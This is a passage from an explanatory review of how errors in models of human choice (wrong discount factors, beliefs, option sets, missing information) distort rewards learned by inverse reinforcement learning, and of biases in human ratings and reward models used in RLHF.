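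### Wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to results, even by the weaker standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a slightly wrong discount factor is not guaranteed to lead to similar policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would.

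To measure the distortion, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale both functions to the same size, and then take the distance between them. Without these steps the distance would be misleading, because doubling every value moves a reward function a long way without changing any decision, while a gap of 0.01 between two options is numerically close to a gap of −0.01 but implies the opposite choice. The resulting distance runs from 0, for two functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a function and its exact opposite. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the machine cannot guarantee that the learned reward will be less than 0.5 from the true one, except in an environment where actions make no difference to what happens next.

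The cause is potential shaping, the ambiguity in which a bonus for arriving at a station cancels a later penalty for leaving it. A machine that assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9 might learn a reward function with a bonus of 270 for reaching the station and a penalty of 300 for leaving it one step later. The two cancel exactly, so the reward function fits the commuter's recorded journeys equally well with or without them. If an engineer then corrects γ to 0.91, the commuter's true discount factor, the penalty counts for 273. The route through the station now looks worse by 3, the equivalent of 30 minutes of travel. The error could be larger still, because a bigger bonus with a matching penalty would fit the records equally well.

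Wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs have a similar effect. If the machine assumes the commuter expects an 80% chance of making the connection, an extra reward for making it and an extra penalty for missing it may cancel out. They would not cancel out if the commuter really expects 79%.

A machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality and kept planning with γ = 0.9 in the same setting would still recommend the actions she takes most often, because its two errors would cancel. That is fine if 0.91 reflects how much she cares about the future. But if her discounting is a mistake, as with Alice at the doughnut shop, the machine will repeat that mistake.

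These are worst cases. An algorithm that favours small rewards, like Ng and Russell's, would probably not learn a bonus of 270. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions a machine may consider, but the true one must remain among them.

They also proved that neither Boltzmann rationality nor maximum causal entropy guarantees a good result when the observed choice probabilities are slightly wrong. With β = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks A 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in counting could therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal does little harm here, because the person loses only 0.01 in value if she gets the option she likes less. It would do more harm if she cared a great deal about the choice but chose very noisily.

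### When better models guarantee better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. But they first proved that when actions are continuous, a human model can be as close as we like to the truth in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the learned reward.

In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward depends on an unknown θ: she likes low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. This person likes low numbers, but she is a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann rule implies to pick any given number in a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she still picks from it less than once in a thousand times, so the Boltzmann rule describes her choices almost perfectly. But if the only recorded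 choice is a 1, the machine wrongly infers that θ is near 1. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and not nearby ones.

They then looked for conditions that rule out such cases. Write θ for the numbers that define the reward, and D for the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations she meets. They proved that

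average of ‖θₕ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2D/c,

where c measures how sharply the probability of each choice responds to θ. So if a better human model halves D, the limit on the squared error halves too.

The proof needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Many simple choices meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid that doesn't. In that grid, going up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

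The limit on the squared error also depends on c. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the reward gaps the machine considers, where p is the probability of picking the better option. The limit is looser when p can get close to 1, because people who almost never pick the worse option reveal little about how much worse it is. With D = 0.01, the limit is 0.19 if p never exceeds 88%, but about 20 if it can reach 99.9%.

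Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the human model relate to errors in the learned reward. They used simulated grids, where people underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued the future, and Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In every test, smaller errors in the human model were associated with smaller errors in the reward.

One test used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then had a machine infer the landing pad's position from the network's behaviour. The machine's human model initially assumed nearly perfect play. As the researchers gradually mixed the imitation network into that model, the machine's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging,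 but the behaviour came from one network that averaged ten people, and the pad's position was the only unknown.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues also proved that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. This result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's because it assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the bonuses and penalties that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases. The limit is also very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows D to be as high as 4.4, whereas a machine that gave each action a 50% chance when the person always picks A would have a D of only 0.69.

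The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many reward functions the machine has to choose between. If people's goals are already specified and the machine has to estimate only one number, a rough human model may be good enough. If it fits a flexible function with millions of parameters, the cancelling terms can arise more easily, and a better human model is not generally guaranteed to improve the reward.

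Watching people in several settings can also remove the cancelling terms. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which setting to request each demonstration in. In simulations, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the person acts optimally apart from a known amount of noise. If she doesn't, its guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal.

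### When a known bias helps

A bias can even make a person's goals easier to infer, if the machine accounts for it. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane with slower traffic, and had a machine infer which of four weights she put on keeping up her speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her weight was, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. One who planned only three steps ahead merged in the same way if she cared little about speed, but drove off the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The probability the machine gave to the true weight started at 25%. On average (a geometric mean), it was still 25% after the machine watched the far-sighted driver, but rose to 50% after it watched the short-sighted one.

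In the random environments, every bias tested except one based on prospect theory could, at some strength, make behaviour more informative about the reward than perfect rationality would. But the machine was always given both the type and the strength of the bias, and all the people were simulated. If the machine had assumed that the short-sighted driver planned far ahead, her swerve would have been misleading.

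### Wrong lists of options

A machine can model a person's psychology correctly and still be wrong about what the person could have done, as with the sold-out strawberry yoghurt. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a machine making the same mistake about a shopper who doesn't notice a cheaper packet of peanuts.

The harm depends on how the machine's list of options differs from the options the person actually had. For example, a customer takes a day-old loaf from a shop where the only other bread left is mouldy. If the machine's list also includes fresh bread, it will have trouble explaining her choice, but it can still infer that she avoided the mould. If its list contains only fresh and day-old bread, she will appear to have chosen the worst option, and the machine will infer that she prefers day-old bread to fresh.

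Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the person's list of options and the machine's, with 24 cases of each, and measured how much reward the machine lost by using the wrong list. The median loss was zero for every kind. The average loss was 0.23 when the machine's list included everything on the person's list plus a better option. It was 2.06 when the machine also left out some of the person's real options, and the largest loss in a single case was 24.7. They therefore suggest that machines err towards longer lists. They generated most of the lists at random, though, so the averages don't show how often such mistakes would happen with real people.

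### Information that was never recorded

People may also act on information missing from the data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, IRL would suggest that B is better for everyone and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of B is ln 3, or about 1.1. A machine that acted on this inference would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

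Their method estimates how much information could be missing. It first fits one reward function to all the patients, then finds the smallest adjustments for individual patients that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. In a simulated navigation task, the adjustments averaged 1.2 when the researchers hid one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they hid two. On real intensive-care records, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with all the recorded measurements matched 63% of treatment decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%.

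Missing information does not account for all of those 26 percentage points. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were nearly optimal, so their method would also count a doctor's habits and mistakes as information that she saw and the record left out. This is the economists' interpretation of noise from the first view, and choosing it over the alternative is again an assumption about people.

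### Which findings IRL needs most

On this evidence, IRL researchers most need to know how far ahead people look and how they discount delayed rewards. Errors about these are the only kind for which there is both a proof that no standard model tolerates them and a simulation in which a machine would have done better to ignore the person. Evans and colleagues have already included hyperbolic discounting in IRL, and Skalse and Abate cite similar work on attitudes to risk. Measuring an individual's horizon is harder, since Kim and colleagues' estimates for driving varied between training runs.

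People's beliefs about how the world works come second. The proof covers them too, and the Lunar Lander players did hold a false belief of this kind, but in Hong and colleagues' tests the damage grew gradually. The options people notice come third. A wrong list of these options can reverse an inferred preference, although it usually does no harm. Eye tracking could help by showing which packets a shopper looked at.

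Habits and context effects rank fourth because none of these studies simulated them. In theory, they could distort the learned reward as much as short-sightedness does whenever they lead people to usually choose the worse option.

Measuring the overall amount of noise in people's choices is the lowest priority, because a wrong β doesn't change how the learned reward ranks the options. It would be more useful to learn whether β differs between kinds of choice, since such differences can lead a machine to give up the wrong thing in a trade-off.

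## Do the findings carry over to ratings of language-model answers?

Most learned reward today comes from people's comparisons of two answers from a language model. The raters follow guidelines on what makes an answer good, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learns to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry rule. Christian describes this training as inverting an implicit model of human decision-making, so errors in that model matter here as much as in IRL.

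Rating an answer differs from most tasks psychologists have studied, though. Someone who chooses between two snacks or gambles usually gets what she picks. A rater reads several paragraphs, often on a subject she doesn't know well, and judges them on behalf of a stranger.

### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

The 2017 study of video clips assumed that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to pick the clip with the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available course of action.

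Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step it takes and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total of −2, so someone who adds up rewards should pick each half the time. Regret also counts where the van ends up:

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most the van can still earn from that place. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and regret counts against a clip, they pick the first 98% of the time.

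The two models can also predict opposite preferences. For example, one clip might end with a car speeding towards a brick wall, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so the first has the higher total, but most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues define regret so that it depends only on the decision, not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad choice even if the ticket wins.

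To test which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, including what every square was worth. The volunteers then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models gave people's actual answers a geometric mean probability of about 54% and 57%, so neither model predicted individual judgements well. But among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that had improved the van's position more.

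The choice of model also affected the learned reward. With few judgements, a machine that assumed regret learned to play almost perfectly more often than one that assumed total reward, but both assumptions worked when there were many. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs it did worse than driving at random.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the machine learns from their judgements as if they were adding up rewards. In the van example, the machine would learn a reward of R + V(s′) − V(s) for each step, which is potential shaping with V in place of Φ. This learned reward would be 0 for steps towards the destination and −2 for steps away. The machine would still find the best route, but if the destination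 moved across town, it would go on penalising steps away from the old one.

This problem disappears when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Because both answers start from the same point, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward if nothing follows them. The problem could return when raters judge one part of a longer conversation. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question gives the user little at that moment but may give a better answer later, and only a rater who looks ahead would credit it for that.

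### Teaching people to fit the model

If a machine's model of human judgement is wrong, engineers can change the model or try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach with the delivery game. All participants learned the same rewards, so any difference between groups should come from how people turned those rewards into judgements.

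| What people received | People per group | Did they move towards total reward? | Did they move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant number, shown for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in how to work out the number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The same training, before judging a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

The first method works only when the experimenter already knows the reward, so it can't be used to learn an unknown one. Rewording the question is much more practical. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version with tunnels that sent the van to random places, another wording moved people significantly towards the regret model, although the researchers had designed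 that wording to favour a different model. These wording effects are uncertain because the groups were tiny and the significance tests treated every judgement as independent, even though each person made up to 50.

Getting people to fit the model did not always improve the learned reward. People who had learned to add up rewards did so more reliably, but the machine learned a comparatively poor reward from their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how little information totals give about the reward. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing those totals cannot reveal the change. But the change would affect the van's behaviour, because a van that gains 1 per step instead of losing 1 collects more reward by never arriving.

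The wording of the instructions given to chatbot raters may also influence what their choices express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a machine sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. A reward model fitted to such choices would partly learn the raters' ideas about teaching.

### Errors in ratings of text

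The largest test of the Bradley-Terry rule on text comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site gives each language model a single score, like a chess player's rating. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of these votes and found that the rule fails for closely related models. The larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, whereas their results against other models implied it would win 60.3%.

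β was effectively 1.37 times as high for two versions of the same model as for unrelated models, 1.26 times as high for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times as high for other models from the same lab. So when the rule predicts that the better of two versions will win 70% of votes, that version wins about 76%. The bus example suggests that this is because two similar answers share most of the features a voter likes or dislikes, which makes the comparison less noisy.

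This is direct evidence that β can differ between kinds of choice, and such differences could lead a machine to make the wrong trade-offs. But Bakshi and colleagues point out that Arena scores a language model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. They therefore treat the idea that reward models have the same fault as a hypothesis. Differences between voters could also produce the pattern.

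In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters have a preference to measure at all, drawing on decades of surveys in which people gave answers without holding an opinion. In ratings of AI conversations and harmful prompts, they found that inconsistent raters also leaned in a particular direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Some of those verdicts were presumably close, so leaving out any group of raters might have reversed them.

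Consistency checks can't catch every problem. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive would both pass, even though they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably sound when one answer is clearly better.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each decision. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. People failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The original choices may still have been sound, because people made them before the swap. When explaining, they could no longer see the two answers side by side and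 may have forgotten what they had read. The same people agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for developers because chance would give 50%.

Wu also reversed some labels at random before training reward models. Reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the network, halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. The Bradley-Terry rule predicts something similar. If 88% of raters prefer an answer and one label in six is reversed, 75% of labels favour it, and the fitted gap falls from 2 to 1.1. The preferred answer still scores higher, which helps to explain why reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing the same number of easy ones, and real raters are most likely to be unsure about close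 pairs.

Raters also respond to features they aren't supposed to judge. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people overestimated the accuracy of answers written in an assertive tone and preferred answers that agreed with their own views.

### What the reward model adds

A reward model can exaggerate a small bias in its raters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected 940. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training on human ratings greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models of human preference on pairs of answers that differed in features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

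Some biases can arise without coming from the raters' preferences. Wu reversed half the labels, so the data contained no information about which answers people preferred. A network trained on these labels gave scores that were more strongly correlated with answer length (0.39) than those of a network trained on the original labels (0.16).

In 2025 Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every possible one-token reply, about 128,000 or 256,000 replies depending on the model. A token is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as one unit. Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. One gave its highest scores to versions of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom"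 and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

Names for some minority groups also scored very low. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appeared mainly in answers that raters had rejected as unsafe. If so, the reward model could have learned to give the names themselves low scores without any rater intending it, even if every rejection was right.

The researchers then compared the reward models with a public website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things such as sliced bread and bike lanes. The rank correlation between people and reward models averaged 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. People ranked the universe first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. But the website's users were volunteers who saw pictures, and they had not supplied the ratings that trained the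 models. The low agreement therefore doesn't show that the reward models failed to match the preferences of their own raters.

Two patterns in the scores resembled human biases. When the question asked for the best thing ever, scores varied more among pleasant words than unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst, scores on average varied more among unpleasant words. People similarly focus on good features when choosing a holiday and bad features when deciding which one to cancel. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, much as people come to like what they see often. Christian and colleagues think this second pattern may have come from the language models that developers used to build the reward models. A reward model can therefore seem to have a human bias that its raters never showed.

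A reward model normally starts as a language model already trained to predict huge amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that starting point remains in the reward model. The researchers asked 54 versions of the question and used established word lists for two kinds of value: agency, which includes success and freedom, and communion, which includes love and friendship. For positive questions, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, and communion words lower, with differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. The original language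 models differed in the same way before anyone had rated an answer.

To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Another team's pair also kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the gap may matter less in ordinary conversations.

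The raters' choices were identical, so the difference between the two reward models cannot have come from the raters. A psychologist with a perfect account of how those people judge answers would have predicted the same reward from both models. Presumably the comparisons were consistent with many scoring rules, and the starting point determined which one the model learned. Researchers can detect this kind of departure from the raters' judgments only by studying the reward models, for example by keeping the ratings fixed and changing the language model that the reward model is built on.

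### Shown in text or only presumed

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, their proposal for a 2026 workshop, state that context effects, anchoring and shortcuts in searching for a good option contaminate the feedback that trains AI systems. They also say that researchers have rarely applied the work on these biases to judgements of open-ended text. The evidence is uneven:

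| Effect | Status in people's ratings of text |
|---|---|
| Noise depends on which options people compare | Shown for votes on chatbots, presumed for reward models' training data |
| Raters give inconsistent answers | Shown |
| Tone and agreement sway raters | Shown |
| Raters overlook a swapped choice | Shown in one study of 50 people |
| A third answer changes the odds between two others | Presumed |
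| People judge by regret | Shown in a game, makes no difference for single complete answers |
| Answers seen earlier change how good later ones seem | Presumed |
| Choosing an answer makes a rater like it more | Presumed |
| Hours of rating change a rater's emotional state and choices | Presumed |

Bakshi and colleagues did test menus of three answers, but with language models as the judges. When they pooled the prompts, a near-copy took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as in the bus example. Within individual prompts, the effect was clear for only two of the four judges. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes the last effect in the table, predicting that the longer raters work, the more they favour unconditionally validating answers. It says that a causal test would have to separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the tasks.

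A decoy experiment on people would be simple to run. Some raters would choose between a short answer and a detailed one. Others would also see a slightly worse copy of the detailed answer. If that copy raised the detailed answer's share of choices, as the large Panasonic did for the medium one, no adjustment to the noise could explain the increase. Developers who collect rankings of several answers would then need to know which other answers each rater had seen.

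*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, concentrates on reducing rater error. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's judgements or let raters discuss an answer first, and whether more time helps. In theory, raters should decide quickly when a comparison is very easy or very hard, because extra thought adds little, but nobody knows whether people do this with AI answers.

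UK AISI assumes that every output has a quality that someone could in principle establish, even if the rater can't see it. This assumption suits computer code, which either works or doesn't, and it lets experimenters measure raters' errors directly, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery game. But if a user asks whether to leave her job to care for a parent, experimenters may have no correct answer to compare with the raters' choices. They could still test whether those choices change when the wording or the alternatives change.
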